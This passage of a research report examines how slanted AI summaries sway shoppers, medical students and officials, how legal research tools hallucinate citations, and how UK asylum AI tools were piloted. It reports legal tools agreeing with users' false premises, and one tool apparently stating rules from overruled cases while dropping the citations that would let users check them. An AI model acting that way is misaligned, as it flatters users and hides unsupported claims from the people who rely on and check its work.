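Qwen3 and Gemma 3, the newest models in the table, favoured the beginning most and changed the tone of interviews most. None of the six is close to the best models of late 2026, and most are small enough to run on a single graphics card, so the table can't show how a current hospital or legal product behaves. It does give some reason to doubt that slant disappears as models improve.

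The tone score is noisy. GPT-4o-mini's labels matched the customers' own star ratings for 92% of 500 sampled reviews. If it mislabelled 8% of sources and 8% of summaries independently, the labels would differ for about 15% of summaries whose tone had not changed, roughly the rate measured for three of the models on reviews. The real noise is probably lower, because if the classifier mislabels a review, it is likely to mislabel the summary in the same way. Noise of this kind could not explain rates above 40%.

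A summary can differ in sentiment from the original without being faulty. In one review, a customer calls a tablet "fun" and "useful", lists several faults and ends by returning it. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral but labelled GPT-3.5-turbo's summary of it negative. The summary leaves out much of the praise but keeps the decision to return the tablet, which is what most shoppers would want to know. One peer reviewer objected that choosing what to emphasise is part of summarising, and that the study had no human-written summaries for comparison. Alessa and colleagues agreed that they could not tell whether the models slant more than people do.

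The order score has a similar weakness. The researchers assumed that every part of a review or interview matters equally, and the peer-review editor replied that if that were true, summarising would have no point. The first lines of a clinical note often give the reason for the visit, so a summary may rightly resemble them.

### A test with shoppers, and what it leaves out

UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports a test of whether a change of tone affects decisions. Seventy people read either original product reviews or AI summaries of them. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals. Summary readers were also willing to pay 4.5% more for the same product.

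The difference is 32 percentage points. The paper and the university's article both describe people as "32% more likely" to buy, but the relative increase was about 62%.

The sample was small, and the researchers picked extreme examples, using only summaries that had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one. Such summaries were rare, making up 3.7% to 4.0% of review summaries for the four models broken down in the earlier version of the paper. If they raised purchases by 32 points and all the others had no effect, the average increase across all reviews would be a little over one point.

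In the same breakdown, GPT-3.5-turbo's summaries were more positive than the source for 7.9% of reviews and less positive for 8.1%. Phi-3's were less positive more than twice as often as they were more positive, so the models didn't consistently make products sound better. Nearly all of these shifts were to or from neutral, rather than between positive and negative.

Summaries that combine many reviews may behave differently. *Soft Deception by Design*, a set of slides on the US Federal Trade Commission's website, concludes that AI summaries systematically overstate how positive reviews are. It finds the bias is strongest where poor information puts consumers at most risk. It also argues that consumers rely most on the summaries when there are few reviews and quality is uncertain.

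The statistical test also makes the shopping result look more certain than it is. The reported chi-squared value of 78 implies about 660 purchase decisions, or nine or ten per person, if the two groups were the same size. The test treats these decisions as independent, but one person's choices tend to resemble each other. The effect is probably large enough to hold up despite this. The experiment shows that a badly slanted summary can change a choice, but it provides little evidence of how often ordinary summaries do.

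### One-sided summaries above balanced search results

In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger experiment and registered their hypotheses before collecting the data. They showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified foods. Every page had the same 12 results for its topic in random order, four about benefits, four about harms and four neutral. Some pages had a 100-word AI summary of those results at the top or in the middle. The researchers had instructed the model, GPT-4o, to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms.

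The summaries therefore added no information, and anyone who read the whole page would have seen both sides. Participants still moved towards the summary's stance on all three outcomes: their attitude to the topic, their intention to act (for example, to drink raw milk) and their support for related policies. The table shows this shift, compared with people who saw no summary, on scales from 1 to 6.

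| Outcome | After a summary of benefits | After a summary of harms | Did it matter whether the summary was at the top? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude | 0.38 | 0.40 | Yes (p = 0.02) |
| Intention | 0.15 (not significant) | 0.35 | No |
| Policy support | 0.06 (not significant) | 0.34 | No |

The shifts in attitude are about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is small. The paper reports effects on all three outcomes because it tested both kinds of summary jointly, but for intentions and policy support only the summaries of harms had a significant effect on their own. The difference between the two kinds of summary wasn't significant, so these results don't show that warnings persuade people more than praise does.

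A summary's position affected only attitudes. Summaries of harms moved attitudes 0.26 points further when they were at the top than when they were in the middle. The difference for summaries of benefits was smaller and not significant.

Summaries of benefits had more influence on people who knew little about the topic, and both kinds of summary tended to have more influence on people who trusted AI in general. Xu and colleagues asked people how familiar they were with the topic after they had read the page, so reading it may have affected their answers.

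The pages were static, so nobody could click on a result, and people hadn't chosen to look up the topic. Real search summaries also aren't usually instructed to present one side. The experiment is more useful as a test of what happens when a summary is slanted, for whatever reason, and the evidence against it is on the same screen. That evidence didn't fully undo the slant's effect.

### Whether the summary comes before or after the source

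In *First Impressions* (September 2026), Wang, Goyal and colleagues varied whether people read an AI summary or its source first. They had 278 people rate four Amazon products (a camera, a dog leash, a baby's changing table and rubbish bags) as possible purchases for a friend. Participants rated each product after reading its description, again after reading either an AI summary or four customer reviews, and once more after reading the other.

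The researchers wrote the slanted summaries by hand, reversing the judgements in Amazon's own summary so that a camera with fast autofocus was described as having slow autofocus. These summaries were more one-sided than Amazon's usually are.

The paper's regression coefficients give the estimated shift in attitude towards the summary's verdict, on a five-point scale, for someone with an average earlier rating:

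| | Summary before the reviews | Summary after the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Negative summary | 1.48 | 0.62 |
| Positive summary | 0.30 | 0.16 |

A negative summary influenced people more than twice as much when they read it before the reviews as when they read it after. Positive summaries had little effect in either position, perhaps because the seller's description had already made a good impression, leaving less room for improvement. The reviews had about the same influence whether they came first or second. When the summary and the reviews disagreed, people sided more with the reviews.

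This is partly good news for retrieval-style tools, because reading the source can still correct the impression left by a slanted summary. But people who see AI summaries of search results are less likely to click through to the pages, according to research that Wang and colleagues cite, so many never read the source. Reading the source also takes much longer when it is a patient's record than when it is four reviews.

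Participants underestimated the summaries' influence. They ranked the summary as more helpful than the reviews in 15.6% of cases, but it had moved their ratings further than the reviews in 27% to 28% of cases. People who don't notice a summary's influence have no reason to discount it, whereas a doctor who gets a recommendation from an advisory tool can see which option it favours and decide how much to discount it.

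Placement had a much stronger effect here than in Xu and colleagues' experiment. A likely reason is that Wang and colleagues made people give a rating after reading the summary and before seeing the reviews. In the search experiment, people could read everything on one page in any order. A doctor who reads an overnight summary, forms a plan and opens the record later is more like the people in the shopping experiment.

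### Medical students and rewritten cases

In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) paid 36 American medical students with clinical training to read short descriptions of patients and answer three yes-or-no questions: whether the patient could manage at home, should come in, and needed something such as a test or a referral. Three students read each text, and no student saw two versions of the same case.

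For 100 of the cases, the researchers produced two further versions. One instance of GPT-4 played the patient and answered another instance that played the doctor. GPT-4 then rewrote the patient's side of the conversation as a third-person summary.

Students recommended managing at home over 30% more often after reading the summaries than after reading the original descriptions, and recommended tests, referrals and other resources 20% less often. They also agreed less with one another. Four language models answering the same questions gave much the same recommendations for every version.

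The direction of the change is worrying, but the study can't show that the summaries made decisions worse, because it had no correct answers to compare the decisions with. The original descriptions came from licensing exam questions and dermatology cases, and exam questions tend to contain unusually strong clues. Some students may have ordered tests after reading the originals because the patients resembled those in exams.

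Wording alone probably didn't cause the change either. In one example, the original describes a 45-year-old man with an itchy facial rash and gives physical examination findings. The summary leaves out his age and sex, and describes the greasy yellow scale as something the patient noticed. These changes mix omission and framing, and the study can't separate their effects. The summaries weren't much shorter than the originals (85 words on average, against 96), so most of the difference came from passing the case through a conversation and rewriting it.

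Gourabathina and colleagues checked whether poor summaries were responsible by scoring how closely each summary's wording matched the original. If anything, closer matches went with slightly more recommendations to manage at home. Missing clues could still be the cause, because on average only about 39% of the original's words reappeared in the summary, and a score based on shared words would barely change if the summary left out the patient's age.

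The more questions and answers a conversation contained, the less often students said the patient should come in (a correlation of −0.56). Longer conversations were also more repetitive, and the researchers suggest that repetition may make a case seem less urgent.

In a separate part of the study, they rewrote patients' messages without summarising them. One version made the patient sound unsure, and another added exclamations and dramatic words. The paper's main conclusion is that these changes affected people less than language models, but its detailed results suggest that the dramatic version did change the students' answers. On whether cancer patients could manage at home, the students' majority answer matched the models' in 38% of cases with the original messages and 94% with the dramatic ones. Most of the models almost never recommended managing at home, so the students must have become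 much more cautious. In the published example, the patient in the dramatic version also asks whether to go to the emergency room, so a more cautious answer may have been reasonable.

### Attempts to remove the slant

Alessa and colleagues tested 18 ways of reducing slant and false statements. None worked across all the models and problems, and several made another problem worse. These are the results for Llama-3-8B's summaries of reviews, for five of the methods:

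| Method | Tone changed | Favoured the beginning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5% | 7.0% |
| Summarise each third separately, then join the parts | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| Adjust the randomness of word choice while the model writes | 13.8% | 15.5% |
| Shuffle the source's sentences first | 21.2% | 11.5% |
| Make negative words less likely | 13.6% | 18.4% |
| Tell the model to be an unbiased summariser | 15.2% | 22.9% |

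The best method for tone lowered the rate by less than one percentage point, and all five methods raised the score for favouring the beginning of the text. Oddly, giving each third of the text equal space doubled that score. This may be because of how the researchers measured emphasis, since all five methods also made the summaries more similar to the source overall.

Making a summariser less likely to use negative words would be a bad idea in medicine. A summariser that avoided "severe", "bleeding" or "allergy" might score well for tone but leave out the warnings a doctor most needs.

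Changing how a tool presents its summaries may work better than changing the model. Wang and colleagues suggest showing users some of the source material before the summary, linking each claim to the text behind it, and warning users when a summary's tone departs from the underlying ratings. Medical records have no star ratings, but the first two suggestions would still apply. A tool could give both sides of a statistic, such as "90% survive the first month and 10% die", so that it doesn't choose which one users see.

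A label that says only that AI wrote the text will probably do less. Slides on the Federal Trade Commission's site express doubt that disclosure alone would solve the problem. Wang and colleagues point out that their participants already distrusted the summaries and were influenced anyway, so a warning meant to make people more sceptical may not reduce that influence.

### Do these effects carry over to professionals?

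Most of the evidence comes from shoppers and members of the public, who had little at stake and mostly no special knowledge. Professionals may be less swayed by how a summary is written. Xu and colleagues found that summaries of benefits had less influence on people who knew the topic. Professionals also answer for their decisions, and many can question the patient or client directly.

There is little direct evidence on whether training removes framing effects, and none of it suggests that it does. The physicians in McNeil and colleagues' experiment shifted towards surgery, as the patients and students did. In the crisis hotline experiment, clinicians responded differently to two wordings of the same model output. The medical students in MedPerturb changed their recommendations when the format of a case changed.

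These studies all have limitations. McNeil's physicians chose for themselves as imaginary patients, which is not how they would choose for someone else. The hotline experiment compared a flag with a recommendation, rather than two versions of a summary. MedPerturb used students and changed the content as well as the wording.

Knowing a subject well may also fail to protect people from a misleading summary of a particular case. A cardiologist should be hard to mislead about whether aspirin helps in heart attacks. But a cardiologist who knows nothing yet about a new patient may be no better than anyone else at noticing that a summary has made the patient's old rash sound more alarming than the record did.

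Alessa, the study's lead author, suggested in the university's article that the influence could be much stronger in a high-stakes setting. It could also be weaker, since people may read more carefully when a mistake would be serious. The physicians in McNeil's study were swayed even though the subject was lung cancer, but nobody's treatment depended on their answers.

Framing should matter most for close decisions. In the drug example, the clinician gives the drug if the risk is below 2%. A reassuring tone that makes a 3% risk feel like 1.5% changes the decision, but one that makes a 30% risk feel like 15% doesn't. If professionals see mostly clear cases, slanted summaries may rarely change their decisions, even if they are as suggestible as everyone else. An experiment could test this by giving practising doctors summaries with the same facts but different tones, for cases both near and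 far from the threshold. None of the studies here did so.

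## Legal research tools and whether lawyers check the sources

An incomplete or slanted summary does less harm if the reader opens the source. Law is a good field for testing whether readers do, because court judgments are mostly public and lawyers have a professional duty to verify what they tell a court. In tests, commercial research tools often cited real cases that didn't support their answers. Courts keep finding lawyers who filed such citations unchecked, but nobody seems to have measured how often lawyers check.

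### Tools sold as free of hallucinations

By 2024, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two dominant legal research companies in the United States, were promoting retrieval-augmented generation as a remedy for hallucinations. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested these claims in *Hallucination-Free?*, first posted in 2024. They compared LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters tools, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, with GPT-4 answering without any documents.

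The researchers assembled 202 questions and registered them publicly before testing the tools, so that they couldn't favour questions the tools had failed. Eighty were general research questions, some of them from bar exam preparation. Seventy depended on a particular jurisdiction or a change in the law, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The other 22 rested on a false premise. One asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight that would have fallen on solar panels.

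Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as hallucinated if it was incorrect or misgrounded. Their example is the question of whether the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage. An answer that says yes and cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the 2015 decision that established the right, is accurate. The same answer citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, is misgrounded. A yes with no citation is incomplete, as is a refusal to answer.

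| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | About 20% | 62% | 17% |

GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026). Retrieval helped, but part of the improvement came from answering less often. Lexis+ AI hallucinated in about 21% of its complete answers, Westlaw's tool in 44% and Ask Practical Law AI in roughly 45%. Magesh and colleagues found that direct answers from the last two, both Thomson Reuters tools, were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

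The researchers deliberately chose hard questions, so these rates don't estimate how often the tools went wrong in ordinary use. The scoring also counted an accurate answer as correct even if it didn't fully address the question, so a tool could leave out a relevant case without penalty. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219, which gave Westlaw's tool more room to make a mistake and its users more to verify.

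### Why finding the right case is hard

In a common-law system, judges build up the law over many decisions, so often no single document answers a question. A tool may need to retrieve several judgments from different years and courts. If the question is new, there may be no document that answers it.

Searching by similarity of meaning also goes wrong in law, where similar words can have unrelated legal meanings. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns defendants who were mistaken about the facts. The tool relied on a source about "moral turpitude", a different concept. When they asked for notable opinions by the fictional Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, it returned a real case, *Luther v. Locke*. The researchers suspect the match came from the plaintiff's surname and the nine appearances of the word "judge".

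Even a document on the right subject may have no legal force. It may come from another state or a lower court, or a later court may have overruled it. When asked about abortion restrictions, Lexis+ AI gave the "undue burden" standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overturned in 2022. The tool had cited a later case, itself still valid, that described *Casey*.

Finally, the model can misread a good source. Westlaw's tool reported that a court had recognised the intellectual property of players in the online game Second Life, but the passage it cited described an announcement by the game's maker, the defendant.

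The researchers estimated how often each kind of failure contributed to a hallucination. The columns add up to more than 100% because some hallucinations had several causes.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor search results | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Authority that didn't apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Faulty reasoning | 28% | 61% | 49% |
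| Agreeing with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Better searching would therefore not have prevented many of Westlaw's errors. In those cases, a relevant judgment was often one click away, and reading it would have exposed the mistake.

### A case cited for the rule it abolished

One answer from Lexis+ AI concerned drivers who can't produce identification. According to the answer, police may make a limited search of places in the car where the driver might have hidden a wallet. It described a California case, *Arturo D.*, in which the court upheld such a search without a warrant, and cited *People v. Lopez*. But *Lopez* is the decision that overturned *Arturo D.*

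Suppose a defence lawyer gets this answer about a client whose car the police searched. The link works, and *Lopez* is a real case on the right subject. Checking whether *Lopez* has been overruled won't reveal the problem, because *Lopez* is the case that overruled *Arturo D.* The lawyer has to read what the court decided about *Arturo D.* Otherwise the lawyer may tell the client that there is no ground for challenging the search, when *Lopez* supplies one.

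Under the study's scoring, this answer counts as incorrect because the rule is no longer law, but its citation is also misgrounded. The answer makes no recommendation, yet it can determine the lawyer's decision as firmly as "aspirin allergy" determined the doctor's. If the lawyer relies on it and doesn't file a challenge, no judge will have a filing in which to catch the mistake.

Another error was more like the omissions in clinical summaries. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against unauthorised sleeping and camping on state land and cited *Byrd v. State*, but left out that the Missouri Supreme Court had struck the law down in that case.

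Magesh and colleagues often saw Westlaw's tool state a proposition from an overruled case without citing the case, which left the user no source to check. They suspect that the software adds citations after writing the text and suppresses those that Westlaw's own system has flagged as bad law. If so, it removes citations from the claims most likely to be false.

### The companies' objections

The first version of the study covered only one Thomson Reuters tool, Ask Practical Law AI, which searches a library of how-to guides and templates. The company objected that this tool wasn't meant for researching case law, according to LawNext, a legal technology news site. The objection was fair, but Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, replied that Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access to the Westlaw tool. The company then granted access, and the Westlaw tool hallucinated about twice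 as often as the other two.

LexisNexis said that its own analysis showed a much lower hallucination rate and that the researchers had defined the term broadly. It had promised that linked citations led to real documents. Magesh and colleagues answer that a tool could keep this promise by linking every answer to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 school segregation case. A position paper, *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026), agrees with them and adds that whether a source supports a claim depends on the jurisdiction, the date and the stage of the proceedings. The broad definition is right for people who act on the answer, because a real case that doesn't support the argument is little help in court.

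The best objection to the study is now that the products it tested are old. LexisNexis released a new version in late April 2024, just after the researchers had tested the old one. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) points out that the study also predates the companies' current assistants, Protégé from LexisNexis and CoCounsel from Thomson Reuters. The rates of 17% to 33% are therefore weak evidence about the tools lawyers use today. LLRX also quotes a legal blog's complaint that the companies disputed the findings with unpublished internal data.

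### Newer tests

Evaluations of legal AI appear slowly while the products change quickly, and *From Process to Evidence* (2026) calls each one a snapshot of particular tools on particular tasks. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) describes an October 2025 evaluation in which the company Vals AI gave 210 legal research questions to three specialist legal tools, ChatGPT and lawyers working by hand. The AI tools scored 80% for accuracy on average, and the lawyers scored 71%.

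On that measure, someone who copied every AI answer would have done better than the lawyers. The lawyers still did better on about a third of the question types, including those that required reconciling conflicting authorities. The specialist tools scored 76% for the quality of sources and ChatGPT 70%, so access to legal databases gave a modest advantage. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters did not take part, and a third large provider, vLex, withdrew before publication.

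*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, October 2026) isolates what happens when the right case isn't among the search results. The test used 5,314 passages from US court opinions, each citing a case, with the court's summary of what that case decided left blank. The model had to choose the missing summary from five options. In 1,670 of the passages, Demir replaced the correct summary with a similar one from another case and added "none of these" as an extra option.

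Six general-purpose language models picked a summary in 38% to 86% of cases where none was right. These were mostly small, inexpensive models with little or no reasoning time, so the strongest systems may do better. Demir also cites research in which the rate of hallucinated citations did not fall consistently across eight generations of ChatGPT models.

The most cautious system, Jev, is a "decision model", which returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. It picked a wrong summary in 30% of these cases. But it also answered "none of these" for 26% of the passages that did have a correct option, compared with fewer than 8% for each general-purpose model.

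### A trial with law students

The best evidence in favour of retrieval comes from a randomised trial reported in *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026). Law students completed legal tasks with Vincent AI, which retrieves legal sources, with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, or without AI. LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025) gives the results for 127 students and six assignments.

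| | Vincent AI | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in quality, on four of the six assignments | 8% to 15% | 10% to 28% |
| Time saved, on five of the six | 14% to 37% | 12% to 28% |
| Hallucinations in the finished work | 3 | 11 |

AI World reports that work done with Vincent AI had roughly the same hallucination rate as work done without AI. The reasoning model added hallucinations but, unlike Vincent AI, deepened the legal analysis in three assignments. Neither tool consistently improved accuracy.

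The hallucination counts are especially useful because they describe finished work, after any checks the students made. If the researchers divided the assignments evenly, students used each tool for about 254 of them, which would mean one hallucination per 85 assignments with Vincent AI and one per 23 with o1-preview. Magesh and colleagues found far higher rates, but they tested other products on harder questions and counted subtler errors. The trial doesn't show whether students caught most of a tool's mistakes or the tool made few, so it can't supply a catch rate for the inequality.

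Both tools helped draft documents, so the trial compared advice and drafting with and without retrieved sources, rather than information with advice. The software dates from 2024, and students in an experiment may be more careful than lawyers working to a deadline. Both companies gave Schwarcz and colleagues free access but no money.

A later trial tested whether people who rely on AI lose the understanding they need to check it. According to Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*, the trial had about 100 students, and using AI at the start of the work didn't reduce their later understanding of the legal principles.

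### Do people open the source?

Researchers don't appear to have recorded how often lawyers or clinicians open the source behind an AI answer at work. The existing experiments used members of the public.

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 American adults answers taken from Google's AI summaries for nine search queries, on topics including gun control and vaccine schedules. People trusted the same text more when it was presented as ordinary search results, so they were somewhat wary of AI.

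Adding reference links increased people's trust in the AI answers and their willingness to share them. Trust rose by about as much when the links were broken, invalid or hallucinated as when they were valid. Citations are supposed to let readers check claims, but here people took them as a sign of quality even when the links were bad. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) also found that citations raise trust, though it cautions that people who report more trust don't always rely on the AI more.

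Li and Aral found that people who trusted the AI more clicked more but spent less time evaluating the results. Clicks are therefore a poor measure of checking, because someone can open a page without reading it closely. This part of the study is correlational, so it doesn't show that trust made people spend less time. Links raised trust most among people with less education, so they may sway lawyers less, though people with college degrees trusted AI answers more in general.

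In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) made a more direct comparison. They had 80 online workers judge whether claims were true, using either passages from a search engine or a language model's explanation. Workers were about equally accurate with either and faster with the explanations, but they relied too much on explanations that were wrong.

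In this experiment the explanation saved time, but workers who got both the passages and the explanation were no more accurate than those who got the passages alone. The result favours plain search over generated text, which is a comparison between two kinds of retrieval-style tool. Models have improved a great deal since 2023, so wrong explanations are rarer, but that doesn't show whether people notice them more often.

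### What court cases show about checking

Lawyers have stronger reasons to check AI output than online workers do. In most of the United States, professional rules require them to be competent and to supervise work others do for them, and courts have said these duties cover AI output. Some lawyers still file what the tool produced without checking it.

In *United States v. Farris* (2026), an appeal against a prison sentence, three federal appeal judges on the Sixth Circuit describe how the defendant's lawyer had a staff member upload court documents to CoCounsel, a tool from Westlaw, one of the main legal research companies. CoCounsel drafted the brief, and the lawyer then worked on the draft for six hours. The brief cited real authorities, but three of its quotations did not exist. It also claimed that an earlier decision, *United States v. Washington*, had reversed a longer sentence like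 Farris's, when the court had upheld it.

The lawyer admitted that he hadn't properly verified the draft. Lack of effort doesn't explain the failure, because he spent six hours supplementing the text. That work evidently didn't require him to compare each quotation with the judgment.

The judges held that citing real cases did not excuse him. They refused him payment for the appeal, replaced him and referred the matter for possible discipline. They cited the study by Magesh and colleagues as a warning that tools from trusted providers also make mistakes.

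CoCounsel drafted an argument in that case, which goes beyond retrieval. Demir mentions a closer example from October 2026, in which the person who wrote several federal court filings admitted relying on a Westlaw AI tool for points of law without checking them. In a third case, *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a government lawyer submitted a brief with fabricated quotations and misstated holdings from generative AI. LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) reports briefs that cited real cases on points those cases never addressed.

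Demir cites a public tracker that has recorded AI hallucinations in 2,203 court matters, more than half of them (1,264) in 2026. In 933 of all the matters, about 42%, someone had cited a real authority for a proposition it didn't support. These numbers show that unchecked use is common enough to trouble courts, but they can't be used to work out how often lawyers check their sources.

- Nobody knows how many filings used AI. The count could rise because more people use the tools, even if each of them checks more carefully.
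- The tracker includes people who represent themselves and, in some matters, judges' own orders. It doesn't describe lawyers alone.
- Many filings come from general chatbots, which invent cases more often than retrieval tools do.
- Courts count only what somebody notices. In *Farris*, the first clue was that the lawyer had left the file name as "CoCounsel Skill Results".
- Errors that lawyers caught before filing don't appear, and neither do errors that persuaded them not to file, as in the example of the car search.

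The fourth and fifth points have opposite effects. Misgrounded citations are harder to notice than invented cases, so 933 is probably too low a count of them. But successful checks, which would make lawyers look better, are missing altogether.

### What checking costs

Magesh and colleagues argue that lawyers must either verify every proposition and citation by hand, which undercuts the time saving, or skip the checks and neglect their duties. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* reports that the law firm Paul Weiss tested an AI product for nearly a year and a half without producing definite figures on efficiency, because checking the output took so much work.

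Checking the cases an AI tool cites can use up the time the tool saves. The lawyers in the Vals AI test took about 23 minutes per question. Suppose reading an AI answer takes 3 minutes and the answer cites six cases. The tool then saves time only if checking each case takes less than about 3 minutes and 20 seconds. The lawyer would save about 8 minutes if each check took 2 minutes, but would be quicker without the tool if each took 4.

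The lawyer also has to weigh that time against the chance of finding an error. If each answer has six citations, and one answer in six contains exactly one bad citation, then one citation in 36 is bad. At 4 minutes per citation, a lawyer spends an average of 2 hours and 24 minutes checking for every error found. A sanction would be much worse than that, but courts may miss the error. If a sanction is as bad for the lawyer as losing 100 hours, and courts notice only one bad citation in 50, the expected loss from leaving an error in is 2 hours, which is less than the time it takes to find it. The client bears most of the remaining harm, such as a lost appeal.

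A more accurate tool gives lawyers even less reason to check. If only one answer in 60 had a bad citation, finding each one would take 24 hours of checking, and few people would keep at it. Clients would still be better off than with the worse tool and no checks, but worse off than with the worse tool and a lawyer who checked everything.

Courts and regulators are trying to deter lawyers from citing sources they haven't checked. The State Bar of California has proposed an explicit duty to verify that cited authorities exist and are accurate, and Texas has proposed that anyone who signs a filing should vouch for its citations, quotations and holdings. The law firm Kegler Brown compared *Farris* with a decision by another federal appeals court and found that judges agree on the duty to verify but differ on how harshly to punish a breach.

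The alternative is to make checking easier, for instance by having software do part of it. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, planted errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs. GPT-5, as an agent that could look things up, caught 84.4% of the errors. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of warnings that are right, was only 55.0%. If both figures describe the same set of warnings, about 59% of the warnings were false alarms. The agent averaged 15 steps per excerpt, and all five models tested struggled with subtle errors.

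*Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) found a similar weakness in leading models, which accepted citations to the right case but the wrong page. Software checkers therefore seem weakest at catching the errors that retrieval tools still make, where the case exists and concerns the right subject.

Software may be more useful for deciding which citations a person should read. Demir accepted a language model's choice only when a decision model agreed with it and sent the rest for human review, which halved the number of wrong citations. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) assumes that summaries of sworn testimony will contain errors and tries to direct readers to the omissions and unsupported claims.

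How many citations to send for review depends on how much worse a wrong citation is than a needless check. Demir tried counting a wrong citation as 1, 5 and 10 times as bad, but knew of no measured ratio for legal research, so a law firm that adopts such a system will have to choose its own.

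## Officials and judges who decide from summaries

An opponent or judge may check a lawyer's citations, but an official who decides a claim from a summary usually faces neither until an appeal, and the person affected may not know the summary exists. The UK's interior ministry, the Home Office, now uses two such AI tools on asylum claims. Ministers say the tools only help caseworkers find their way around the evidence, while critics say they influence which evidence caseworkers see. The Home Office has released error rates for the summaries but nothing on how caseworkers handle faulty ones.

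### Who reads what in an asylum claim

An asylum seeker in the UK normally has a short registration interview and then a longer one, where they explain in full why they fear going home. The Home Office records and transcribes the longer interview, and the applicant or their lawyer can get the transcript. A caseworker, who may not have conducted the interview, decides the claim in writing. Refused applicants can usually appeal to a tribunal.

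*The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion by three barristers for the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, explains what an asylum caseworker has to decide. The applicant must show that they probably have a characteristic, such as a religion or a political opinion, that could lead to persecution, and that they probably fear persecution. The caseworker then decides whether there is a reasonable likelihood that the applicant would be persecuted if they returned. Most of the evidence about the applicant comes from the interview. Caseworkers use policy notes published by the Home Office to learn about conditions in the country.

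The Asylum Case Summarisation tool condenses transcripts that can run to 50 pages or more. The Asylum Policy Search tool finds and summarises the country notes to answer caseworkers' typed questions.

| | Before the tools | With the tools | What the applicant can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| The interview | Caseworker reads the transcript | Caseworker reads a summary and must also read the transcript | The transcript, but not the summary |
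| The country | Caseworker searches the policy notes | Caseworker asks the search tool and must also open the notes | The notes, but not the tool's answer |

Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) points out that the country notes are already summaries. A caseworker who reads only the tool's answer will therefore miss any detail about one region or one small religious group that either round of summarising leaves out.

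### What the pilots could and could not test

The Home Office tried both tools between May and December 2024 and published the results in its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025).

| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | May to June and September to October 2024 | October to December 2024 |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
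| Caseworkers without it | 15, then 15 | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |

The summaries saved 23 minutes, or 32%, so caseworkers without them must have spent about 72 minutes reviewing a transcript and those with them about 49. The search tool saved about 12 minutes before the interview and 25 while caseworkers wrote the decision. Caseworkers logged these times themselves, and the Home Office chose the offices because they were available.

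In a survey after the first phase, 77% of the 26 users who replied said that the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42% thought that it gave the right amount of information, and 23% (six people) were not fully confident in it. Users of the search tool were more positive about its accuracy, with 79% of the 39 who replied confident that its answers correctly represented the country notes.

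Technical specialists read every interview summary before any caseworker did. They removed the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete, and caseworkers handled those claims in the usual way. This was a sensible way to protect applicants during a trial, but it means we can't tell from the pilot whether caseworkers would have noticed the errors. In the inequality that compares summaries with advice, the 9% is an estimate of how often the summariser errs (*o*), but the pilot gives no estimate of the share of errors that users catch (*v*).

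The same problem affects the finding on decision quality. Reviewers applied the Home Office's normal quality checks to a sample of decisions from both groups, and a similar proportion passed. The evaluation doesn't give the sample size. Since the specialists had already removed the summaries they thought faulty, the result suggests that good summaries don't make decisions worse, but it is little evidence about the effect of bad ones.

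The evaluators interviewed 11 caseworkers to find out whether they relied too heavily on the summaries. None felt that the summary had influenced their decision. These answers are weak evidence, because the shoppers in Wang and colleagues' experiment underestimated how much AI summaries had influenced them.

The Home Office acknowledged that the pilots were small and recommended a larger evaluation after the rollout. According to an earlier answer by Norris (2026), also titled *Asylum*, the Cabinet Office's Evaluation Taskforce had agreed the methods. Outsiders can't check those methods in detail. In June the ICO, which regulates freedom of information, found that the Home Office was entitled to withhold further information about the evaluation (*Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026).

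### What happened after the rollout

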